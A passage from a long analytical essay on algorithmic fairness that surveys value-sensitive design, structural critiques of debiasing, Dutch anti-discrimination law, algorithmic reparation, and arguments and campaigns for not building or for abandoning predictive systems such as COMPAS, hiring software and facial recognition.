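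Defenders of participation reply that these are faults in how developers carry it out. Fish and Stark want affected people to represent their own interests from the beginning instead of having designers speak for them. *Equity Bias* is more cautious. It rejects token consultation but stops short of giving participants full power to decide, arguing that patients, for example, shouldn't choose one another's operations.

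The Wikipedia researchers consulted early and changed the software within weeks, but they had unusually strong reasons to listen. In 2014, volunteers had fought the organisation that runs the site over a new way of displaying images. By 2017 their rules banned disruptive research, and a researcher who ignored the ban could lose the right to edit. Job applicants have no such power over an employer's software, and the welfare recipients Amsterdam consulted about its screening model had none over that model. The results from Wikipedia may therefore be due as much to the volunteers' power as to the method.

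Even there, organisers had more power than the newcomers the algorithm ranked. Organisers could turn down a recommendation and complain about the algorithm, but newcomers didn't know it had ranked them unless somebody wrote to them.

### How often the method reaches working technology

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviewed 219 papers published between 1996 and 2016. Nearly half carried out none of the three investigations, and 63 only analysed values. Only 17 developed technology using all three, and four of those reported going back to an earlier investigation. In 11 of the 17, the team mainly matched values to features of existing technology, relying mostly on its own knowledge.

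Of the 37 AI studies in Cociancig and Heuer's review, 21 included all three investigations, a higher share than in the older review. But the two reviews started from different sets of papers. Cociancig and Heuer had already excluded 155 papers that contained no investigation, along with those that modified the method. Leaving similar papers out of the older review, and counting only the 63 that analysed values and the 17 that built something, gives a share of about one in five, compared with more than half for AI.

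In most of the AI studies, the "technical investigation" involved translating values into design requirements, usually without a clear procedure. Written requirements alone don't change how a system treats people. Some teams collected comments on a prototype and postponed the redesign. Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating any stage, although repetition is supposed to be central to the method.

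Bias wasn't the main concern of these studies either. Autonomy came up in 17 of them and privacy in 15. Where freedom from bias appeared, researchers had more often drawn it from their reading than from the people they consulted. That could mean affected people care less about bias than researchers do, or that an individual can rarely see a disparity, since an applicant knows about their own rejection but not everybody else's. Consultation is therefore a poor substitute for measurement, even if it helps people decide what to measure.

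Both reviews count stages of a process, so neither can show whether the resulting systems treated people better. Zhu and colleagues measured the effects on people, over one week in their main analysis, and found a possible benefit for the group that was already better off. I would want to see two teams build software for the same purpose, with only one using the method, while researchers follow the people affected for at least a year.

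### Can it end in a decision not to build?

Value-sensitive design can lead a team not to build something. This happened on a small scale on Wikipedia, where organisers' objections stopped the team from automating invitations. If people strongly opposed every version of a system, the same rule would leave nothing to build. For conflicts that designers can't resolve, Friedman and Hendry suggest looking for an action people can agree on, or pausing until they reach a consensus, which may never happen.

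The method also allows for solutions that aren't technical. Friedman and colleagues want designers to consider changing rules and institutions as well as technology. A company that began by asking about hiring software could end up changing how managers rate women instead of using software.

Fish and Stark think that perhaps the most important step before design begins is deciding whether a formal model is appropriate at all. They also think some technologies are so harmful that careful design makes little difference. Simon and colleagues conclude that algorithms shouldn't make some kinds of decisions.

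But a design team usually starts work because somebody has already decided to pay for a system. Although the method gives designers evidence for recommending against the system, it doesn't give them or the people they consulted the authority to stop the project.

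## Is the real cause outside the software?

Dutch public agencies often depend on records from outside organisations. A housing association can usually afford a reliable system for supplying them, but a private landlord or a childminder often can't. As a result, software that looks for irregularities may select the small providers' customers for checks more often. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes this problem. An engineer could raise the threshold for those customers so that fewer face checks, but their providers would still send poor records.

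Many critics think that most algorithmic bias has a cause outside the software. They usually mean structural injustice, which is disadvantage that institutions and history produce even if no single decision-maker is prejudiced.

### From unequal schools to delayed reform

According to the structural argument, even an accurate model can pass on an unequal society's advantages. *A broader view of discrimination* describes a hypothetical employer that uses education to predict job performance. Applicants from richer families went to better schools and learned more there, so education does predict performance and the data contain no error to correct. The model therefore ranks those applicants higher. If every employer uses a similar model, applicants from richer families get the better jobs and pass the advantage to their children.

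Correcting a model doesn't change the institutions around it, such as schools. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues explained that engineers tend to overlook this because they simplify a problem by drawing a boundary around it, usually with the data and the model inside and the people who use the model outside. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap. For example, a court might buy a risk score with equal error rates across groups, but its judges could follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others.

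Critics also argue that debiasing shifts attention and authority to engineers and the companies that employ them. In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that work on bias distracts people from asking whether a system should exist, and that successful debiasing can do harm. For example, face recognition that works equally well on everyone is also more effective for surveillance.

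Balayn and Gürses, in *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), are more concerned with who makes the decisions. If lawmakers rely on companies to debias their own systems, the companies decide what counts as discrimination and how much correction is enough. They found that European Union policy documents favoured correcting datasets and wrongly suggested that models trained on the corrected data would not discriminate. Balayn and Gürses would keep debiasing for the narrow uses that suit it, but they also want independent audits and a right for affected people to contest a system and demand redress.

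There is some evidence that authority does shift in this way, though not always because engineers want it. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public organisations. Several said they shouldn't be the ones to decide how much disparity a system's benefits can justify, but felt organisations left too much of that decision to developers. A Dutch state commission also found that officials often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision about whether it is desirable.

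The last part of the argument is that software lets institutions put off reform. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks studied automated systems in American programmes for poor people. According to *A broader view of discrimination*, she argued that these systems make poverty look like a fault in certain people, hide its structural causes and use up money that could pay for deeper change.

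One can accept only part of this argument. Face-analysis programs became much more accurate for darker-skinned women after their makers improved them, without any reform of society, so not every disparity has its main cause outside the system. The claim about delayed reform is the hardest to support, as one of the best-known critics admits.

### Narayanan's category error

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes writing it as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In a later essay, written in 2025 and published in 2026, Narayanan argues that people who ask whether algorithms can be fair usually confuse an algorithm's statistical behaviour, such as its error rates, with whether an organisation treats people fairly, which depends on its staff, its rules and the society around it. Narayanan calls it a category error to answer a question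 about the organisation with a statistic about the algorithm.

When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than black defendants, largely because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. *A broader view of discrimination* also cites research in which the same judges were more likely to override the score's recommendation for black defendants. An auditor who checked only the scores would have missed both effects.

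Narayanan also asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found equal error rates for black and white defendants. Judges would still have used predictions to decide whom to detain before trial, and some philosophers object to locking anyone up for a crime they might commit. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure when the benefits of detention outweigh its harms. They asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail, and concluded that no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Other survey questions might give a different answer, but equal error rates can't settle whether detention is justified.

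Hiring software is Narayanan's main example of a technical remedy that covers up a deeper problem. Suppliers advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product can predict who will do a job well. When German journalists tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants on video, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A program like that could select men and women at equal rates and still be bad at choosing employees.

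Employers use such programs mostly for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on poorer people. The usual fairness measures can't detect this because they only compare applicants within one system, which leaves out the people who never face it. Narayanan suspects that companies buy the software because it saves money and spares them from admitting that they don't know how to pick good workers. On this view, correcting the software's bias is "a bandage for a bandage", because the software is itself a bandage over a broken hiring process.

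Narayanan gives three reasons why harms have persisted through a decade of work on fairness:

- Many disparities are symptoms of broken institutions, which need reform movements of their own. Criminal justice has such a movement, with mixed results.
- People often have no way to get an explanation or appeal. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Appeals need human staff, so they reduce the savings that made automation attractive.
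- Some disputes are political. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery on grounds of cost and efficiency, and the share of white people living in those areas was over double the share of black people. No formula can determine how much of that gap Amazon ought to close.

Narayanan proposes instead to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organisations in which people and software make decisions together. Researchers would examine how officials set goals, how those goals become rules or models, and what caseworkers and judges do with the results. They would still use numbers, but would count things that studies of models usually leave out, such as the cost of handling appeals. They might also find out when staff should overrule the software. In one study, about a tenth of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because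 they had information it lacked.

Few studies have measured those wider effects, even in the best cases. The new target that Obermeyer and colleagues proposed for the hospital program removed most of the measured bias from its scores, but this doesn't show how many more black patients would have got a nurse, or whether their health would have improved.

Narayanan writes that many scholars assert or imply that small corrections block larger reforms, but that this claim is hard to test. Suppliers of hiring software have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. This shows that a narrow focus on bias can suit companies, but to show that it also delayed reform, researchers would need to know what employers would have done without the audits, perhaps by comparing similar places where only some employers adopted them.

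### What a fairness measure can establish

Weerts approached the problem through the law. The Institute had asked whether engineers' statistical methods can show that an algorithm discriminates or prevent it from discriminating. With a few exceptions, Dutch law forbids direct discrimination, such as using someone's sex as a criterion. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify the rule.

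A fairness measure helps with part of this test. In one of Weerts's invented examples, software selects 60 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women for a job. She then compares men and women with similar experience.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience | 40% | 30% |
| Much experience | 80% | 80% |

The difference in experience explains most of the gap, though women with little experience still do worse than similar men. The table can't show whether the job requires experience or why women have less of it. It also can't show whether the applicants are the right people to compare, since some qualified women may not have applied. To answer these questions, the employer needs lawyers and people who know the work, in addition to data scientists.

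To keep the rule, the employer has to show that it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does no disproportionate harm. No fixed percentage decides this. Engineers often borrow the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80 per cent of another group's, but Weerts points out that it has no legal force in the Netherlands.

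Weerts is more critical of methods that prevent disparities by training a model under a fairness constraint. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags more people in one group. It may have too little information about that group, the labels may be faulty, or the group may break the rules more often, perhaps because the rules are harder for its members to follow. A constraint on error rates treats all three cases alike. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview Cursor published at her university in April 2026, Weerts discussed a rule requiring equal selection of men and women and said there are "a billion ways to achieve that". Many of those ways are unrelated to the reason for wanting equality.

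This agrees with the theory of damaged data, in which a constraint repaired the model only if engineers had good evidence about how the damage arose. Weerts concludes that optimising for a constraint without investigating the cause isn't an effective way to prevent discrimination, but that doesn't mean a constraint never works.

None of her 14 interviewees said they used these methods, and several had reservations about them or opposed them. The group is small, and ineffectiveness may not be the only reason they don't use them. A separate threshold for each ethnic group might count as direct discrimination, and Weerts describes where to draw the line between preventing discrimination and giving a group preferential treatment as a difficult question of values.

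The interviewees tried to deal with causes more directly. Some collected extra data, and more organisations had begun to check people chosen at random, so that their records no longer covered only people officials already suspected. But some obstacles were outside the interviewees' control. Some had little say over the target variable, and some described organisations that avoided testing for discrimination for fear of harming their reputation.

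In its own guidance, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), the Institute tells organisations to find the cause of an unjustified disparity before choosing a remedy. It adds that they may not use an algorithm if they can't fix the unjustified over-selection of a protected group.

### The case for correcting the model anyway

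People discriminate too, and their prejudices are harder to examine. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compared the hospital study with a hiring experiment from years earlier, having worked on both. He and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers thousands of invented CVs with names that sounded either white or black. The white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more replies, but the experiment took months and couldn't show why any particular manager had turned someone down. In the hospital study, the researchers could find the bias in existing records, trace it to the algorithm's target and test a replacement.

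Nobody has an equally dependable way to correct bias in managers. *A broader view of discrimination* cites a 2009 review of almost a thousand attempts to reduce prejudice, including diversity training. Few of the published studies were experiments in real workplaces or schools, and those gave little evidence that the training works.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the legal version of this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager accused of discrimination can give a false reason, or may not know the real one. Investigators can rerun a model with an applicant's details changed, or see what happens with a different target. But they can do this only if the law makes companies keep their data and models and open them to inspection. This condition often isn't met. The researchers who studied the Ontario college's early warning system,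 for example, had to build a replica of it.

Some evidence from practice favours software. A 2002 study found that American mortgage lenders who replaced their staff's discretion with automated rules approved nearly 30 per cent more minority and low-income applicants and predicted defaults more accurately. The study found an association, so other changes in lending may have contributed. Weerts cites an audit of student grant fraud checks in the Netherlands, which found that staff who selected students by hand for home visits chose those with a non-European migration background six times as often as other students. An algorithm trained on those choices would have copied them, but abandoning algorithms wouldn't have made the staff fairer.

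Software creates one danger that individual managers don't. If many employers buy the same hiring program, an error in it may cause all of them to reject the same applicant, while someone rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another company. A correction would also reach all those employers, if somebody discovers the error.

Studying a model can also draw attention to injustice beyond it. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued that computing research can help people who want deeper reform by measuring social problems, making officials state their aims precisely, showing what technology can't do, and bringing new attention to old injustices. Narayanan agrees that work on algorithmic bias has brought such attention, partly because bias in one central system is easier to measure than bias spread across thousands of separate decisions. This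 counts against the claim that technical work on bias only distracts from structural causes.

Alice Xiang defends correction most directly in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?* (2024). Xiang separates whether to ban a technology from whether to improve it. In the United States, police have wrongly arrested several black men after faulty face-recognition matches. If the police are going to use the technology anyway, making it less accurate for black people won't protect them from surveillance, but it will lead to more wrongful arrests. Those who suffer most from such mistakes are often the least able to pay for bail or a good lawyer.

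Powles and Nissenbaum could reply that greater accuracy makes a ban less likely, because it removes the most embarrassing failures. That may be true, but it is another version of the claim Narayanan considers hard to test. It is more certain that people would be wrongly arrested while the failures continued. If a correction is cheap and clearly prevents harm, it seems wrong to withhold it in the hope that continued failures will lead to reform. An expensive correction is harder to justify, because the same money might do more good elsewhere.

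### Remedies that leave the model alone

Organisations can often reduce a disparity without changing the algorithm. One of Weerts's interviewees described people whom the authorities selected for checks because they had sent the wrong information or didn't know that they owed a payment. Officials could write to them beforehand to explain what to do. If fewer people make the mistake, the next year's records will contain less of the disparity, whereas changing the algorithm's threshold would not make the mistakes less common.

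Susan Dynarski and colleagues tested a similar idea in Michigan. Many poor students with excellent test scores never applied to selective universities, even where financial aid would have made them cheaper. They sent some of these students flyers about a scholarship at the University of Michigan, and sent a comparison group only a postcard with the application deadlines. Both groups could get the scholarship, but the students who received the flyers were more than twice as likely to apply and to enrol. Even a fair admissions model couldn't have helped students who didn't apply.

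Courts can do something similar. Judges sometimes use risk scores to predict which defendants will miss a hearing. In New York City, people accused of minor offences often missed their hearings and then faced arrest. A clearer summons form and text-message reminders reduced the number who missed hearings. The reminders helped defendants from every group, especially those from heavily policed neighbourhoods, who were more likely to be arrested in the first place.

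Another remedy is to spend money on helping more people instead of on choosing them more precisely. Juan Carlos Perdomo, who led the study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings, has shown that this can do more good under certain conditions. In an invented example, a city has €100,000 for tutoring that costs €500 per student. If it chooses students by a simple rule based on grades, 45 per cent of them need the help, so it tutors 200 students, including 90 who need it. If it spends €30,000 on a model that raises the share to 60 per cent, it can tutor only 140 students, including 84 who need it. If the model raised the share to 70 per cent, the city would reach 98 students who need help, and the model would be worthwhile. A comparison of accuracy alone would favour the model in both cases.

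A right of appeal corrects individual mistakes after they happen. It can help someone whose circumstances no engineer foresaw, and it doesn't require proof that a whole group has suffered. But reviewing decisions costs money, and according to people inside Amazon, the company found it cheaper to trust its algorithms than to pay staff to investigate whether it had wrongly dismissed delivery drivers, as long as it could easily replace them. Appeals also help only people who know about them and have time to use them, so a system that relies on them may still fail its poorest users.

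Organisational remedies can also have unwanted effects. Some American universities gave new parents of either sex extra time to earn a permanent post. The policy raised men's chances of getting one and lowered women's, probably because the men did less of the childcare and used more of the time for research. Organisational remedies therefore need the same testing as technical ones, and can address the cause just as poorly.

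### Algorithmic reparation

A more ambitious proposal is to use algorithms to compensate for past injustice. In *Algorithmic reparation*, the sociologist Jenny Davis sets out this idea, which she developed with Apryl Williams and Michael Yang. They reject what they call algorithmic idealism, the belief that computers with good enough data and mathematics can reveal a meritocracy that already exists in society. Because past discrimination has shaped people's schooling, wealth and health, a neutral comparison of their present qualifications will favour people with historical advantages.

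Designers who followed this approach would first ask how a group came to be disadvantaged and who gained from it. They would plan redress with the community, and software might play only a minor part or none. A bank, for example, might find that earlier lenders had refused mortgages in black neighbourhoods, leaving families there with less wealth to pass on. It could then offer better terms to people from those neighbourhoods and pay for housing advice, instead of aiming only for equal approval rates among today's applicants. Davis concentrates on algorithms partly because they are now part of most institutions and broad demands for reparations may be too ambitious to succeed.

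Davis's case against existing methods is weaker than the case for redress. Davis argues that fairness research isn't working because bias persists, but crime also persists in cities with good police, and judging the research requires asking how much bias there would be without it. Davis also describes fairness methods as attempts to erase social differences from models. This is true of some of them, but reweighting and separate thresholds require information about people's groups and deliberately treat those groups differently. These methods lack an account of why a group deserves redress and how much would be enough, which reparation could supply.

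American law may be an obstacle to correcting racial bias. Xiang notes that the Supreme Court has increasingly treated any classification by race as suspect, even when its purpose is to undo earlier discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. If courts applied the same reasoning to algorithms, they could forbid many corrections that take race into account, and explicit reparation would probably be among the first they rejected. A scheme based on where a family had lived might be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

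### Who must repair an inequality they didn't create?

Amazon's delivery map gave people in white neighbourhoods another advantage, though the company didn't cause the segregation of American cities. Narayanan considers it unjust to minimise costs in a way that perpetuates such inequalities, but he thinks the public should decide how much a company must do about them, because any precise answer depends on contested political values. The company still has to choose where to deliver before the public has decided.

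Xiang argues that developers have a stronger duty not to spread society's injustices through their models, because they create the models and can control them more easily than anyone can control society. On this view, responsibility depends on what a developer can change as well as on what the developer caused. This helps explain why the maker of the hospital program was responsible for its choice of target, but not for the unequal care that made this target misleading.

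The European test that Weerts describes gives a more practical answer. An organisation can be liable for indirect discrimination even if it didn't create the underlying inequality. It must look for less harmful alternatives and use one that is effective, affordable and feasible, even if that option costs marginally more or works slightly less well. Under a rule like this, Amazon would have had to compare its map with others that included more black neighbourhoods. If a small extra cost had closed much of the gap, Amazon could not easily have justified its map on grounds of efficiency.

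Decisions that harm people call for more care than decisions that deny them a benefit. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to compound an earlier injustice by using its effects as a reason to treat the victims worse. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think this principle is too broad. If past segregation has concentrated crime in poor neighbourhoods, police who respond to a robbery caught on camera there expose people already harmed by segregation to further risks, but few would call that response unfair.

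Loi and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Film of a robbery would be, but past crime figures for a neighbourhood often would not, if crime clusters there only because of segregation and poverty. When evidence fails this test, they urge more caution in using it to punish people or restrict their freedom. Some crime forecasts pass, since a busy station, for example, would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

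A lender could apply the same test to its model. An applicant's repayment history would probably still be informative in a just society, while a postcode might predict default only because earlier lenders had lent too little there. The lender would then have reason to drop the postcode, even if its predictions became slightly less accurate. But because it can't observe a just society, it has to rely on a historical account of how the neighbourhood became poor, which a model trained on repayment records can't provide.

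## When should a system not be built?

Debiasing and careful design usually start after someone has decided to have a model. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) study that decision. They call deciding not to build a proposed system "non-development" and deciding to stop building or using one "abandonment".

The idea that some technology should not be built is older than most research on algorithmic fairness. In 2011 Eric Baumer and Six Silberman complained that studies of how people use computers nearly always end by recommending something to design. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, they suggested asking whether a low-tech approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more harm than the problem it addresses, and whether it would solve only a version of the problem that a computer can handle. Hiring software that predicts managers'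 ratings has this last fault if the company's real problem is how managers treat women.

In 2020, Solon Barocas and colleagues, including Fish and Stark, ran a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* at one of the main conferences for fairness researchers. The title covers building and deployment as well as design, which reflects a practical change, since courts and employers were by then already using many of the disputed systems.

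People may oppose a system because they think its aim is wrong, it doesn't work, it gives its owner too much power, or its flaws would cost too much to repair. These objections need different evidence, and making the model more accurate would address only some of them.

### The aim is wrong

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire written as a technical paper about a fictional company that turns lonely old people into food. The company's algorithm finds people with few social connections, estimates their age from photographs and sends drones to collect them. An audit then finds that the algorithm is biased, because it selects 44.6 per cent of white men who aren't transgender, but only 11.2 per cent of African-American women who aren't transgender and 2.3 per cent of African-American trans men.

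The engineers respond by collecting data on 3,000 more people, especially from the groups that the algorithm had overlooked. The improved version selects between 41 and 57 per cent of every group. This is a clear case of levelling down, because white men are as likely to die as before, while the average selection rate across the 30 groups rises from 9 per cent to almost 50. The company also introduces an appeal procedure, which gives each person ten seconds to object to the drone.

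The joke works because fairness measures compare how often a system selects each group but don't cover what happens to the people it selects. The same figures would look just as fair if the company were delivering free meals.

One way to tell whether an objection concerns a system's aim is to ask whether it would still hold if the system made no mistakes and treated every group alike. If it would, debiasing doesn't answer it. But real aims are seldom as easy to judge as the one in the satire. Even a perfect prediction of who will reoffend wouldn't settle whether people should be detained before trial, and critics need an argument about detention that the satire doesn't supply.

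Consulting more people doesn't necessarily help either. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the joke with a language model that each society can adjust to its own values, so that one society can process the elderly and another can process women or immigrants. It satirizes research on making models fit the values of different groups. Manders-Huits's objection to value-sensitive design also applies to this research, because recording people's values doesn't justify them.

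### It doesn't work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes debates about ethical AI for often skipping the question of whether a system works or provides any benefit. If it doesn't, making it equally accurate for everyone achieves very little.

Such a failure can go unnoticed for years. In 2017, the American company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study measured an AUC of only 0.63.

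Epic eventually stopped selling that version of its sepsis model. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic released another version with different inputs and a different target, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. The failure was a good reason to withdraw the product, but it didn't show that nobody should try to predict sepsis. Evidence that a system doesn't work can also go out of date quickly, because models keep improving.

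The reason not to build a system lasts longer when the information it needs doesn't exist. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple formula that used two of them predicted reoffending almost as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment, so no model can predict them from earlier records.

How well a system must work also depends on what people do with it. A weak prediction that someone will miss a court hearing may be good enough for deciding whether to send them a text-message reminder, but it is a poor reason to keep them in jail.

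### It gives its owner too much power

Critics of facial recognition often argue that the technology could do more harm as it improves. San Diego's police used a system called TACIDS to compare photographs of suspects with a database of mugshots, and it also helped immigration officers. The system was more likely to falsely match people whom the police had arrested before. Better software might correct these errors, but as Johnson and colleagues point out, more effective surveillance could also put more people in prison and separate more families.

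The owner of such a system can be a private landlord as well as a government. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, resisted their landlord's plan to control the entrances with facial recognition. Equal error rates would have spared some tenants from being locked out, but the landlord could still have recorded when each tenant came home. Tenants could hardly avoid this, because they had to use the entrances to get to their apartments.

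Whether a system should be built depends on what it would let its owner do, who could stop the owner and whether people could avoid the system. Public support doesn't settle the matter. In one survey, 60 per cent of Indian citizens supported using facial recognition to identify protesters, but protesters may need protection from the majority.

Defenders of facial recognition can answer that laws should restrain the system's owner, for example by requiring a warrant for each search, instead of denying them the technology. This is reasonable where courts enforce such laws. Some uses, such as unlocking your own phone, also give nobody power over anyone else, so the argument supports banning certain owners and uses more than banning the technology itself. Somerville, Massachusetts, took roughly this approach when it barred its own employees from using facial recognition.

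### Its flaws cost too much to repair

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest case of this kind. It uses "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future event in a person's life, then base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it selects applicants by predicting their first-year marks, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

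One paper begins with an imaginary American state that abolishes the minimum driving age and gives licences to people who a model predicts are unlikely to have an accident. The state expects accidents among teenagers to fall by 15 per cent, even with 10 per cent more of them driving. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licences. Some families move house to improve their children's scores. Because accidents are rare, the developers had trained the model partly on speeding offences, and it works less well than they hoped. Teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks.

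Wang and colleagues see the same seven problems in real systems.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | If a court demands higher bail because a model predicts reoffending, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from what people care about | Courts want to know about future crime, but models predict arrests |
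| The training data don't match the place of use | In some areas violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in one tool's training data, so courts detained too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Models of missed court hearings put defendants with the same true risk in very different risk groups |
| Algorithmic corrections can't remove differences in performance between groups | Error rates conflict when base rates differ, and a correction leaves the reasons for the difference in place |
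| Proper appeals use up the savings | None of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer people a satisfactory way to challenge a decision |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose own kidneys failed at a younger age |

"Against Predictive Optimization" collects 47 possible examples of predictive optimization from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and checks eight important ones against all seven of its objections. The eight include COMPAS, the hospital program that predicted costs, Upstart's lending model and a tool that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

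Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations, but concrete evidence in only 22. COMPAS had concrete evidence against it on six of the seven points, while Velogica, which assesses life insurance applicants, had none. The researchers attribute the gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. That is plausible, although secrecy about a product doesn't show that it has a particular flaw. They picked systems with serious consequences and enough public documentation, so the pattern may not hold for all 47.

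### Who should have to prove it?

Wang and colleagues use these findings to argue that the burden of proof should shift to developers. Developers sell their systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public accepts them on that basis, so a system that doesn't deliver these things lacks legitimacy. The seven problems arise from steps that all such systems share, so people should expect a new system to have them too. Its developer should have to show that it doesn't, rather than civil rights groups having to prove harm one system at a time.

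The developer would have to answer 27 questions, between two and five for each objection. A developer with no satisfactory answers couldn't go ahead. Good evidence can overcome this presumption against building the system, and Wang and colleagues would demand less evidence for some uses than for others. They have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements. They set a higher standard where the consequences are severe, where people can't go elsewhere, or where the decision imposes a burden such as detention.

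They deliberately leave out the argument that the institutions around a system are unjust. An official who buys a risk score can say that reforming criminal justice is somebody else's job, but can't say the same about checking whether the score works.

It is less clear whether the seven flaws are beyond repair. A developer can retrain a model on local data, choose a better target, replace a complicated model with a formula that people can check, or test the decision in a trial. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that each change moves the system a little further from predictive optimization. That makes their thesis hard to refute, because a repaired system no longer counts as predictive optimization.

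The argument against building a system is stronger as a claim about cost. A court that pays for local data, a proper trial of the software and staff to hear appeals may spend more than it saves in judges' time. An organisation may not discover this until it has tried to build the system, as Amsterdam did before it cancelled its welfare-screening model.

### What would happen instead?

If a city refuses to buy software, its caseworkers keep making the decisions, perhaps with worse results, and they don't have to answer 27 questions before turning down an application. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do other serious harm.

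Suppose that a benefits office wrongly turns away some people who are entitled to help. These figures are invented.

| Entitled people wrongly refused | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 20% | 30% |
| Caseworkers with software | 8% | 16% |

With the software, members of group B are twice as likely as members of group A to be wrongly refused help, compared with one and a half times as likely without the software. Scrapping it would leave 14 more of every 100 entitled people in group B without help, but an auditor who looked only at the ratio between the groups might still recommend doing so.

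The office could find out which situation it is in by randomly assigning applications to caseworkers alone, caseworkers with the software, or staff who follow a simple scoring rule. The simple rule is worth including because, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand have been about as accurate as machine learning. Even if the software beats unaided caseworkers, it may be unnecessary if the simple rule does as well.

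Researchers would then count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals in each group, the time people waited for corrections, and the full cost, including appeals. They would also have to investigate a random sample of refusals under all three methods. Otherwise they would miss people who were entitled to approval but gave up after being refused.

Where places are scarce, the trial could include a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues suggest this for college places and research grants, where nobody can predict success very accurately. They doubt it would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more.

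The existing evidence is usually weaker than a randomised trial. The 2002 study of American mortgage lenders, for example, wasn't one. A trial could show whether a system works and is worth its cost, but someone who objects to the system's aim or its owner's power could accept the results and still want it stopped.

Not building a system can also deprive people of benefits. This loss is easy to miss because the people it affects don't know they missed out and no incident database records them, whereas someone insulted by a chatbot can post a screenshot. Chappidi and Singh cite research by Jimin Mun and colleagues, who asked members of the public about the effects of not developing particular AI tools. People wanted to avoid technical solutions to problems that weren't technical, but they also feared losing the tools' benefits.

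### How campaigns bring a system down

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that people considered harmful, 16 of them outside the United States. By the time of the study, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The researchers chose well-documented cases from different fields, so this figure isn't a success rate. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned if a single user had dropped it. For example, dozens of American police forces used PredPol's crime predictions, and some continued after others had stopped.

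The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

Discovery can take a long time. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it. In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence, which is difficult if they can't run the algorithm. Missouri had announced its plan for an algorithm to allocate home care, so legal aid groups and researchers were able to work with nurses to estimate its effects on 1,200 patients.

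Dissemination means getting other people to notice. Oregon's child welfare department had been piloting a screening tool for four years when it decided to drop the tool, two weeks after an Associated Press story. The dialogue that follows isn't always friendly. When a user reported harmful advice from an American eating disorders charity's chatbot, one of the charity's executives accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation.

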